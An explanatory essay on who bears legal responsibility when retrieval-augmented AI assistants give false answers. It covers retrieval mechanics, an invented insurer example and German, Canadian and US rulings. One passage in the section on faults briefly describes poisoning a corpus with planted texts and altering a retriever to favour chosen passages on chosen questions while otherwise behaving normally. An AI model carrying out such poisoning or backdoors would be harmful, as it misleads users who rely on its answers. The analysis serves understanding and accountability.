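# Who answers for what an AI says when a third-party retriever supplied the content

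## How a replaceable retriever shapes an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called the retriever searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question. A language model, called the generator, then receives that text with the question and writes the answer. Many customer-service assistants, legal research tools and chatbots with web search work this way. Because little more than text passes between the retriever and the generator, an organisation can replace the retriever or its documents without changing the language model. Organisations often buy or rent the retriever or documents from other companies.

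When such a system gives a false answer, it is hard to say who is responsible. The company whose name is on the assistant did not write the answer, the company that trained the model did not choose the documents, and the people who wrote the documents may never have heard of the assistant.

In an invented case, an insurer runs an assistant on its website, and a customer whose kitchen has flooded asks it how long she has to file a claim. The assistant answers 90 days, but the deadline under her policy is 30 days. She files on day 52, and the insurer rejects the claim.

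### From documents to an answer

The insurer starts with a corpus, the collection of documents that the assistant can draw on: policy booklets, help pages and letters to brokers. Software cuts each document into passages, because a whole booklet covers too many subjects to match well against one question. The length of a passage is a choice. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name, cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. The hosted service described in OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* makes passages of 800 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of a word), each overlapping the next by 400. If a cut separates the sentence with the deadline from the heading that limits it to commercial policies, the retriever can fetch the sentence without the heading.

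An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The models in Google's *Embeddings* produce 3,072 numbers per text unless the customer asks for fewer. The vectors go into an index, the data structure that makes a fast search possible. All of this happens before any customer types a word. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the retriever compares that vector with the ones in the index. A common measure is cosine similarity:

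$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

Here *q* is the vector of the question and *p* the vector of a passage. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the two lengths leaves only direction. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a primer for lawyers (Zhang 2026), explains that this lets a short question match a long document. The retriever sorts the passages by score and sends the top *k* to the generator. The score does not depend on whether a passage is true or whether a policy is still in force.

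A passage's score also depends on the model that embedded it. Suppose the insurer's index holds three passages and, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, each vector has two numbers instead of 3,072. In this invented example, embedding model A turns the customer's question into (4, 3), and embedding model B turns it into (3, 4).

| Passage | Vector, model A | Score, model A | Vector, model B | Score, model B |
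|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Home claims must reach us within 30 days of the loss" (current booklet) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | (12, 5) | 0.86 |
| "You have 90 days to file a claim" (withdrawn booklet) | (5, 12) | 0.86 | (8, 15) | 0.99 |
| "We pay approved claims within 14 days" (help page) | (0, 5) | 0.60 | (24, 7) | 0.80 |

The top left score, for instance, is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. If *k* is 1, the generator receives only the 30-day passage under model A and only the 90-day passage under model B, even though the documents, the question and the generator are the same. If *k* is 2, it receives both passages under either model, and the answer depends on how it handles the contradiction between them.

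Real scores behave the same way. OpenAI gives a table of scores for the question "When did we go to the moon?" Scored by embeddings, a sentence about the lunar landing of July 1969 ranks first with 65%, and a sentence about eating a moon cake ranks last with 28%. Scored by shared words, the moon cake sentence ranks first with 40% and the landing sentence ranks last with 0%. The results of two good embedding models differ less than this, but still a great deal. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) found that pairs of such models shared only about half of their top 50 results. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026), a paper on testing RAG systems, treats a new embedding model or a new *k* as an ordinary configuration change, and notes that changing *k* can cause or fix a fault.

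In the last step, software joins the passages and the question into one text for the generator, usually under an instruction. Zhang's typical example tells the generator to use only the excerpts and to admit it if they do not contain the answer. The instruction is only more text in the generator's input, and nothing in the software blocks a sentence that no passage supports. Zhang therefore overstates its effect in saying that it forces every sentence of the output to rest on a piece of evidence or to be an "I don't know". On a standard set of questions, the early system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. It could use partial clues or what it had absorbed in training, and a generator can produce a wrong deadline in the same way.

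### Replaceability as a design aim

Lewis and colleagues, most of them then at Facebook AI Research, wanted a system whose knowledge people could update without retraining it. They distinguished two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is whatever the generator's trained weights hold; non-parametric memory is the index. Their generator was BART, a model with 400 million parameters, tiny by present standards, and their index held Wikipedia. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

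$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor comes from the retriever and is larger for passages that match the question better. The second comes from the generator and is the probability of the answer given that passage. If the retriever gives the 90-day passage a weight of 0.8 and the 30-day passage 0.2, and the generator copies the figure from whichever passage it is given, "90 days" is four times as likely as "30 days". Most current systems have dropped this sum and give the generator all *k* passages at once, so the retriever influences the answer by selecting those passages.

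To show that the index could be replaced, the team built one from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and another from December 2018. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between those dates and, with each index, asked the same model questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?" The model named the 2016 leader 70% of the time with the 2016 index and 12% of the time with the 2018 index. It named the 2018 leader 68% of the time with the 2018 index and 4% of the time with the 2016 index.

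The paper rightly presents this as an advantage, but it also means that the insurer's assistant, with last year's booklets in its index, gives customers last year's deadline even though the generator works exactly as its makers intended. The test was small and used one kind of question. A present-day generator may follow its passages less readily because it has far more in its weights, but the design has lasted. The team also replaced the retriever with BM25, an older method that matches keywords. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 31.8% on one set of open questions but rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%, on a fact-checking task, so even then the better retriever depended on the task.

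The parts of the 2020 system were not fully separable, however, because the team trained the half of the retriever that embeds questions jointly with the generator. They kept only the document half and the index fixed. Deployers now commonly combine ready-made parts whose internals they cannot access. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, give the example of a campus assistant at the University of Mississippi, which combined a closed embedding model from OpenAI with GPT-3.5-turbo.

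### How deployers obtain the parts

The deployer, here the insurer, is the organisation that assembles the system and offers it to users under its own name. A component supplier is anyone who provides the deployer with a retriever, embedding model, index, corpus or search service. The supplier can be a large company under contract or a stranger who put a file on the internet.

Many embedding models are free to download. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted more than two million models in 2025 by its own count (Hugging Face, 2026). *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026) reports that the most popular in a July 2026 snapshot was a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255.4 million downloads. One company's servers can fetch the same file thousands of times, so this figure doesn't count deployments, but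 it gives some idea of how much may depend on one freely shared model. A deployer that downloads a model can at least keep the same copy for as long as it likes.

A customer that rents an embedding model cannot control when the supplier retires it. Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* gave customers end dates of August 2025 and January 2026 for two older embedding models. Vectors from Google's first and second Gemini embedding models are incompatible, so a customer that moves from one to the other must embed its whole corpus again. This is the step from model A to model B in the table above.

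With a hosted index, the deployer uploads files and the supplier's service splits them into passages, which it embeds, stores and ranks. OpenAI lets customers adjust passage size, the number of results (10 by default, 50 at most), the minimum score and the balance between keyword and embedding matches. Customers can also have the service automatically rewrite the question before the search, which adds a step between what the customer asked and what the retriever looks for. For example, rewriting shortens "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" to four words.

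When a deployer rents web search, the corpus is the public web. The service described in Anthropic's *Web search tool* costs $10 per 1,000 searches. The model decides when to search, and the deployer can list sites to allow or block. In newer versions, the model can also write code to filter the results before reading them, so the generator does part of the retriever's work. Suppliers can also withdraw search products. Microsoft retired its public Bing search interfaces on 11 August 2025 and directed customers to a replacement, Grounding with Bing Search.

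Connectors are software that links an assistant to data held elsewhere, such as a claims database or another firm's service. Microsoft's platform for building assistants offers file search, web search and links to outside services on one menu. Each connector an insurer adds brings in text that someone else may maintain or may have stopped maintaining.

### What each party can see and change

Five parties are involved in the answer. They include the model developer, which is the company that trained the generator, and the source author, who wrote the document a passage came from.

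| Party | Can usually see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Source author | Its own text, but seldom the fact that an assistant used it | The text, though old copies stay in an index until someone refreshes it |
| Component supplier | How its part works, and whatever queries or files customers send to it | The embedding model, the ranking, the terms of service, whether the product exists |
| Deployer | Questions, answers, its own corpus, and the retrieved passages if the service reveals them | The choice of parts, the corpus, *k*, the instruction, what appears on screen |
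| Model developer | The generator's training, and passages as they arrive if it hosts the model | How the generator treats passages that are doubtful or contradict each other |
| User | The answer and any citations | The wording of the question, and whether to check |

A deployer that keeps its own corpus on its own machines is best placed to see what the retriever supplied, but one that rents these parts may see much less. According to Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools*, developers can see the search query and the links to the pages behind an answer, but neither they nor users get the raw content that the search returned. Anthropic encrypts the text of the results it sends back to the deployer, leaving at most 150 readable characters of each passage that the answer cites. OpenAI's *File search* is less restrictive because it includes retrieved passages in its response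 if the deployer asks for them, but a deployer that never asked will have no record to check afterwards. An insurer that rents web search may therefore be unable to read the text that produced "90 days". It can follow the link, but the page may have changed since.

Users depend on document labels, and when a deployer passes in its own documents, Anthropic's citations carry the source and title that the deployer supplied. If the insurer's staff have filed the withdrawn booklet as "Home policy, current", the flooded customer sees a citation to the current home policy. She can discover the mistake only if she can open the document and find a date inside.

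One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic each supply both generators and search, and the insurer is a source author whenever its own staff wrote the page. Suppliers also try to settle in advance who is responsible for what. In a notice on responsible use, Google accepts responsibility for providing a model that converts text to numbers, but says that "users", meaning deployers, "retain full responsibility for the data they input and the resulting embeddings". This division is odd because the embeddings determine which passage comes first, and the deployer cannot see how the model arrived at them.

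### Five ways to arrive at 90 days

At least five different faults could put the same sentence on the customer's screen, and a different party was best placed to prevent each one. Whether that party also owes the customer anything is a separate question.

The source may have been false. Perhaps someone writing a help page typed 90 instead of 30, the retriever found the page, and the generator repeated it accurately. The source's author is then closest to the error. Here the author is probably a colleague of the people who run the assistant, but with web search it could be a broker or a hobbyist. Lewis and colleagues warned in 2020 that probably no outside source of knowledge would ever be entirely factual.

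The retriever may instead have missed the right passage even though it was in the corpus. If the 30-day clause ranked eleventh and *k* was 10, the generator would have relied on a passage about travel claims, for which the limit is 90 days. If the embedding model ranked the clause badly, the component supplier is the most responsible. The deployer is nearly as responsible because it chose the model and set *k*, and it becomes the most responsible if its own way of splitting documents separated the clause from its heading.

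An outdated passage is a different fault, because the text was correct when its author wrote it. The insurer shortened the deadline and left the old booklet in the index. The deployer is closest to this fault because it decides what enters and leaves the corpus. But its control is incomplete. OpenAI warns that searches can briefly return content from a removed file, and Microsoft warns that Bing can take several days to pick up a changed page. During these delays, the search supplier is closest to the fault.

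Sometimes the retrieved passages are correct but the generator makes a mistake. For example, it receives "30 days for home claims, 90 days for travel claims" and gives a customer whose home flooded the 90-day figure. The model developer is closest to this error, but the deployer has contributed if it chose a cheap model for a job with legal consequences or wrote an unclear instruction.

The remaining possibility is that someone tampered with the system. They may have poisoned the corpus by adding text that the retriever will fetch and that will mislead the generator, or altered the retriever to favour chosen passages on chosen questions while behaving normally otherwise. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, planted texts lead a system to name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The attacker is obviously closest to the error but can seldom be held to account. Among the five parties, the nearest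 is whoever controlled the point of entry, which is the deployer for its own corpus and the component supplier for a retriever altered before delivery. No party has that control over a poisoned page on the open web, since neither the insurer nor the search company wrote it and its nominal author may not know that it has changed.

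## The view that whoever gives the answer is responsible for it

The customer whose kitchen flooded will take her complaint to the insurer, because its name is on the website, she has a contract with it, and it rejected her claim. She has probably never heard of the company that supplied the embedding model, and she cannot tell whether that model, an old booklet or the generator produced the figure of 90 days. People who hold the deployer responsible think she should not have to find out.

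Supporters of this view also point out that the insurer chose the parts of the assistant, and that it could have chosen others or kept questions about deadlines for its staff. The insurer benefits because software answers customers more cheaply than employees do. The assistant also answers in the insurer's name, so a customer reads "you have 90 days" in the chat window much as she would in a letter from the insurer.

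The sums are often so small that hardly anyone would pursue an unknown software supplier for them. According to Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026), the Swiss provider GoMo had to repay a customer 44 francs after its chatbot led to a wrong bill, and even that took weeks of dispute.

Holding the insurer responsible can also give it a financial reason to choose a more accurate search service. Suppose, with invented figures, that one service leads to 20 wrong deadlines a year and a second, which costs €4,000 more, leads to 5, and that each wrong deadline costs a customer €500. The second service prevents €7,500 of losses for an extra €4,000. An insurer that has to compensate its customers will buy it, but one that does not will be tempted to save the money. This assumes that the insurer can learn both error rates before it buys, which may be difficult.

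Giovanni Vetrugno, an auditor who teaches private law in Milan, bases responsibility on control. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, he argues that a company's board need not understand every output of a system but must be able to govern the system itself. Others base responsibility on benefit. PPC Land, a news site on online advertising, quotes Daniel Rijo of the agency Havas Media Germany, who argues that a company cannot call itself a neutral host if it turns other people's content into its own answer and so removes the reason to visit the sources. The site also cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an AI summary appeared.

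### The Munich judgment on Google's AI Overviews

German courts have developed this view in the most detail. The leading decision is LG München I (2026), issued by the Munich Regional Court I on 28 May 2026 in case 26 O 869/26. It concerns AI Overviews, the texts that Google's generator produces in response to a search, with links to web pages beside them.

The claimants were a publishing house with 12 brands, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes as GeraMond. In January 2026 someone searched for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies and described subscription traps. A second overview six days later also mentioned bills for phone calls that had never taken place.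 The first source listed, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still brought up much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

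German law distinguishes between a person who makes a damaging false statement and one who only helps others find it. A court can order the first, called a "direct interferer", to stop even if nobody was at fault. Under older case law, operators of ordinary search engines belong to the second group and have to act only when someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Google argued that it belonged to the second group too, because its overviews only displayed other people's information. The court disagreed and prohibited most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

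The court relied partly on the form of the text. The overview affirmed the query, grouped the alleged tricks under a separate heading and ended with advice on what to do. The linked pages were not arranged this way. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and in the court's view only Google could influence the algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own.

The court gave more weight to the claims that appeared in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies or accused them of constantly changing their names. Google could not have been passing these claims on from someone else, because nobody else had made them.

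The remaining reason is that if Google had to react only to obvious violations, a person harmed by a claim that takes some research to disprove would have no adequate remedy against anyone. The publishers could not have obtained an order against the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims in the overview. The court saw no practical obstacle to a stricter duty, since Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting their authors.

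Google's lawyers also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that users may be able to check, but held that a speaker remains liable for a statement even if further research could refute it. It drew on a German press law rule about people who read only the front page, under which a publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, whatever the article inside adds. The court reasoned that an overview is just as complete and that nothing in it indicated it might be unreliable. It added that the function would be much less useful if people had to open every link before believing the overview.

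A deployer that prints a clear warning above each answer might still avoid responsibility, because the court relied on the absence of such a warning. But the remark about usefulness would count against that deployer too. If an insurer offers an assistant so that customers don't have to read the policy booklet, it can hardly blame them for not reading it.

The publishers lost on two statements. The first was the overview's statement that they worked with a debt collection company. The court did not find this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, so the publishers had to show it was false, and their affidavit did not address this. The second, that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dishonest means, appeared in neither overview. The court would not prohibit a conclusion that readers might have drawn themselves. Each publisher bears 10% of the court costs and Google bears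 80%.

The case is narrower than some accounts suggest. The court thought Google's duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. The order is also interim, forbids only repetition and awards no damages. A similar order to stop saying "90 days" would not help the flooded customer, who needs money for a claim she has already lost.

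Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No decision on an appeal had become public by early December 2026. The case will not go past the higher court in Munich to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, because German procedure does not allow appeals to that court in interim proceedings.

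Another court, the Aachen Regional Court, has already adopted this reasoning in an injunction of 24 September 2026 over AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search (case 8 O 268/26). *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that AI Mode had described a former hospital director as a convicted sex offender, apparently because it confused him with another man who had held a senior post at the same clinic. The newspaper articles it linked to did not name the former director. *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, by the law firm Löffel Abrar, explains that the court expressly followed the Munich ruling and suggested that Google could check a disputed answer by putting the victim's objections to its own AI. The court ruled without hearing Google, so its decision is weaker support than a second contested judgment would be.

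### Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Air Canada

The Frankfurt Regional Court considered an AI Overview on 10 September 2025, eight months before Munich (case 2-06 O 271/25). Plastic surgeons had objected to a summary about penis enlargement. PPC Land reports that the court dismissed their application because the text, in context, was "ultimately not false", but thought that a summary with a real error could unlawfully obstruct competitors. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes this as an antitrust argument. It depends on Google's dominant position in search, so it would be of little use against an ordinary insurer. Two weeks later, the Hamburg Regional Court applied the law of personality rights to something a chatbot had made up (case 324 O 461/25). Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the same result under different statutes. The convergence is real, but it consists of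 only a few decisions, one of which the claimants lost. The Regional Court of Berlin II issued another decision only days after Munich, and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses the two together.

The decision closest to the situation of most deployers is the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's ruling against Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments (12 May 2026, case 4 UKl 3/25). Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The chatbot on the company's website answered yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. The directors had never completed any specialist training. After each answer the chatbot offered to book an appointment, so the company's benefit is unusually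 easy to see.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment. The court treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct and refused to regard the chatbot as a third party that the company had only failed to supervise. Aesthetify argued, as Google had, that customers know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. The court replied that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if its customers distrusted such answers. The court cited no research for its view of consumers, but its point about why the company used a chatbot is harder to dispute.

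The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and in June CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not yet final. No ruling from that court on a false answer by a chatbot or an AI overview had appeared by early December 2026.

An earlier Canadian case resembles the insurer's even more closely. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date. He bought tickets at the normal price, flew and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. It also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the page with the correct rule.

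The airline also argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats this decision and Hamm as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to static text.

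The Canadian decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a deployer that had taken such care could in principle defeat a similar claim. That care would not be a defence against an injunction under German law.

### Control over rented parts

Google built the system it offered to users. It supplies the generator, maintains the index and ranks the pages, so the Munich court had no reason to ask which part had failed or who had made it. An insurer that rents its embedding model from one company and its generator from another cannot change how either model works. If a company is responsible for an answer because it influences the algorithms, that reason applies much less to the insurer than to Google.

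The other Munich reasons apply better to the insurer's case. The insurer's assistant also composes its own sentences, no matter who made the retriever. If it invents a deadline, the people who wrote the retrieved documents did not state it, and the customer has no more of a claim against them than the publishers had against the linked websites. If "90 days" was in the withdrawn booklet, the argument from invented claims does not apply, although the insurer wrote that booklet itself.

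The court was confident that Google could compare its text with the sources, but only some deployers can make that comparison. An insurer that searches its own corpus can if it keeps the retrieved passages, but one that uses a third-party web search service may not have the source text.

The Hamm decision offers a looser idea of control that fits components supplied by others. Aesthetify said that an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had developed and configured the chatbot and given it a vector database (an index of embedded passages) containing only Aesthetify's web pages and answers to common questions. The consumer association did not accept this account, and the court did not need to verify it. Both sides agreed that the company's website had not called its directors specialists. If Aesthetify's account is right, the company deployed a RAG system that it had neither built nor configured,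 and the system's corpus was accurate.

On this basis, Aesthetify argued that it could not have foreseen the false answers, and that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused them. The court found that Aesthetify had enough control because it set the limits within which the chatbot worked, and that the chatbot's unexplained inner workings made no difference. After the complaint, the company had the chatbot switched off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist) and a filter that removed the word from answers. In 2021, the Federal Court of Justice had already treated contracts assembled by an online document generator as the conduct of the company behind it, even though no human decided on the individual text.

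An insurer has this kind of control no matter who supplies its retriever, because it can change the instruction, filter the answers or withdraw the assistant. But the court used a repair made after the mistake to infer that there was control before it. Suppressing one word is easy once someone has reported a false title. A filter for wrong deadlines is harder to write, because "90 days" is the right answer for some policies.

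The court partly addressed this difficulty with an alternative argument. Even if Aesthetify were liable only for a lack of care, it should have expected people considering cosmetic treatment to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and should have made sure of the answer before launch. An insurer can likewise expect questions about filing deadlines. It cannot anticipate every question about how two policies interact, and the argument from care is much weaker for those it cannot anticipate. The court's main argument covers these questions too, because it treats every answer as the company's own conduct. The court left open only the case of a user who provokes a false answer with a loaded question. A copyright judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025) makes a similar distinction: the operator of a language model controls what the model produces in response to simple prompts, but can lose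 that control to a user who provokes the output.

The Hamm court also held Aesthetify responsible for its contractor, under a rule that makes business owners answer for unfair competition by their employees and agents. The rule fits a consultancy that builds a chatbot for one client. It is less clear whether a company that sells the same hosted index to thousands of customers is an agent of each one, and the court did not have to decide that.

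The EU's AI Act indirectly supports a broad view of who is responsible for an answer. The Munich court called Google a "provider" in the Act's sense, though it found that the Act gave the publishers no claim. The term covers a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. An insurer could therefore be a provider even if it wrote none of the software.

### Small deployers

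Trade publications quickly applied Hamm to much smaller businesses. ZWP's *Wer steht ein für das, was die KI sagt oder empfiehlt?* (2026) tells dentists that an AI's statements are the practice's own, and *KI-Chatbots* (2026) applies the ruling to insurance brokers and the portals they use. A dental practice with a handful of employees cannot examine an embedding model. It may not even know which one its chatbot uses, or when the supplier replaces it. The practice then answers for an error it did not cause and could not have foreseen. Liability cannot make people more careful about things they cannot control, so the economic argument for it is much weaker here. Liability could also drive small businesses to give up useful tools, or to buy only from the largest suppliers.

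Defenders of the view reply that a practice which cannot inspect a service can still decide how to use it. It can choose a supplier that shows the retrieved passages, or limit the chatbot to booking appointments and have a person answer questions about prices and qualifications. Aesthetify's repair was an instruction and a word filter, both within a small business's means. Businesses can insure against the errors that remain. *Wer haftet, wenn KI einen Fehler macht?* (2026) announced an October 2026 guide from Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, on how companies can identify, manage and cover AI risks. Insurance spreads the cost of errors over many businesses, but it prevents few errors unless insurers charge less for safer systems.

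The reply is most persuasive when one compares the practice with its patient. The practice knows little about its retriever, but the patient knows nothing about it, did not choose it and has no contract with its supplier. A small deployer's ignorance is therefore a better reason to let it recover its loss from the supplier than to leave the loss with the patient. Whether it can recover anything depends largely on the contract, and a supplier's standard terms may make the customer wholly responsible, as Google's notice on its embedding models does.

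## The view that an answer assembled from web pages is still a search result

Suppose the insurer's assistant had searched the open web instead of the insurer's own booklets and had found "90 days" on a broker's page. Neither the insurer nor the search company wrote that page. People who see such an answer as a search result hold the broker responsible for the figure, and think whoever runs the assistant doesn't have to act until someone reports the error.

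People who hold this view argue that an AI answer does in full sentences what search engines have always done, which is to copy text from other people's pages, rank it and show extracts with links. The links lead to the people who made the claims. No company can check the whole web for truth, and the broker is more likely to know where the figure came from. A correction on the broker's page also reaches every search engine and assistant that draws on it, once they have refreshed their copies, while a correction in one assistant helps only that assistant's users.

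Grünecker adds that liability for every generated sentence would give operators reason to suppress too much. A search company gains very little from showing any one warning about a dubious shop, but a lawsuit from the shop could be expensive, so the cautious choice is to omit the warning even if it is true. The firm also cites an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat model providers as having authored everything their models produce. This is weak support, because a code about transparency and risk management can leave open who the author is.

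### Notice in German law

In German law, an "indirect interferer" merely helps others find a damaging statement. A court can order it to stop only after it has breached a reasonable duty to check. For a search engine, this duty normally begins when someone reports a violation, which SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) calls "notice and take-down". The rule for search engines rests largely on two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice.

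On 14 May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on autocomplete (case VI ZR 269/12). A company that sold food supplements online and its founder had sued Google because the search box added "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud) to the founder's name. The court held that these suggestions implied a real connection between the founder and those terms, and that they were Google's own content because its software had produced them. But offering autocomplete was not itself wrongful, so Google was not liable from the moment the suggestions appeared. It could be at fault only for failing to take reasonable precautions, which generally meant acting once it knew of a violation.

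The Munich court treated whose statement an AI answer is and when the duty to act begins as separate questions, though arguments about AI answers often merge them. A court can call an answer the operator's own content and still require notice before that duty begins. The Munich court held Google directly liable for its overviews, but Grünecker points out that it imposed no general duty to monitor them and suggested that an operator may have to check an answer against its sources once someone complains.

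The ruling of 27 February 2018 (case VI ZR 489/16) concerned ordinary search results. A couple wanted Google to stop listing pages on which members of an internet forum insulted them, and the court refused. It held that Google had neither written the pages nor adopted them as its own, and that a general duty to check pages in advance would endanger search engines, without which people could hardly use the web. Google therefore had to act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that was obvious at first glance. The court's examples included child pornography, calls to violence and obvious cases of mistaken identity.

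Mistaken identity is a common fault in the AI cases. The former hospital director in the Aachen case could have sent Google proof that the convicted man was someone else, and under the 2018 rule that would probably have been enough. A wrong filing deadline is harder to verify, because an employee of the search company would have to find out which policy the customer holds and read it to see that 90 days is wrong. The rule also doesn't help the first person harmed, because nobody has complained yet, and the flooded customer learns of the error when the insurer rejects her claim.

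The EU's Digital Services Act gives similar protection to companies that store other people's content, until they learn it is illegal. LG München I refused Google this protection for its overviews because it regarded them as Google's own content.

### The Berlin judgment on perfume imitations

Four days after the Munich ruling, on 1 June 2026, another German court described the same product as a search result. The claimant in LG Berlin II (2026), case 52 O 62/26 eV, belongs to a group that makes branded perfumes. When users asked for "Duftzwillinge" ("scent twins", or cheaper imitations) of a particular brand, AI Overviews and AI Mode named companies that sell them and linked to their websites. Advertisements for originals and imitations sometimes appeared above the text. The claimant sought an EU-wide order to stop its trade marks from appearing in these answers.

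Under EU law, the owner of a trade mark can act only against someone who *uses* the mark. The Berlin court took two conditions for use from the Court of Justice of the EU. The user must have control over the use, since only someone with control can obey an order to stop. It must also use the mark in its own commercial communication, so that an ordinary observer would connect the mark with its business. In 2010 the Court of Justice held that Google did not use trade marks that advertisers had booked as keywords, even though it earned money from them. In 2022, in a case brought by the shoemaker Louboutin, it held that an online shop may be using a mark when it presents other sellers' goods alongside its own in a way that makes them look like its own.

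The Berlin court found that Google met neither condition. It held that a reasonably attentive user recognises AI answers as a "new search result format" and does not expect Google to write content of its own. The court pointed to the links, extracts and preview images around the text, and said that Google did not need to add a disclaimer. SKW Schwarz report that the court relied on a link behind every statement. But in the judgment the court mentions only numerous links, and adds that the result would be the same if the text did not expressly refer to its source.

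The court held that Google had no determining influence over what the answers contained. It reasoned that the content depended on which pages other people had published and how well they matched the question, and it saw no sign that Google favoured its advertisers. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that the operator picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers are structured and displayed. Bridgeman (2026), in *When an AI Search Engine Mentions Your Brand, Who Is Actually Speaking?*, makes a similar point about crawling, ranking and judging which sources are reliable.

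The court's account is wrong as a description of retrieval. In the insurer's example, using a different embedding model changed the answer from 30 days to 90, even though no document changed. The court's point is easier to defend if it meant only that Google did not steer its answers towards particular brands, which may be enough for trade mark law.

Even in that narrower form, the point would not help most deployers. The court contrasted Google with a website operator from an earlier trade mark case. That operator's internal search engine selected results by analysing customers' behaviour, and the Federal Court of Justice had held the operator responsible because it had brought about the selection itself. An insurer that decides which booklets go into its corpus is more like that operator than like Google.

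A trade mark judgment may also be of little help with false claims. A company uses a mark only if it promotes its own business with it, but a false accusation harms its victim whether or not it promotes anything. The Decoder notes that the perfume answers seem to have summarised the linked pages fairly accurately, so the court never had to decide who is responsible for a falsehood. The court also didn't test the rule on notice, because the perfume company had said it was not accusing Google of failing to act after learning of violations by others.

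SKW Schwarz considers the two judgments compatible because both depend on whether an answer looks like a search result or like the operator's own statement. The outcomes are compatible, but the courts described Google's control in incompatible ways. The Munich court found that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google had no decisive influence on the result. A higher court that hears both arguments will have to choose between these descriptions or explain why control means different things in the two fields of law.

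### Section 230 and paraphrase

American law protects search engines more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Nagel-Bennett (2024), in *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?*, explains that if a search for someone's name leads to a libellous blog post, that person can sue the blogger but not Google.

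A federal appeals court applied the rule to a misleading extract in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley had found a Google result in which his name followed the words "indecency with a child". The words came from an unrelated case listed before his in a digest of court decisions. The court held that Google was immune, even though its software had shortened the text and Google had left the result up after he complained. Unlike German law, Section 230 therefore does not impose a duty on a search engine once it has notice.

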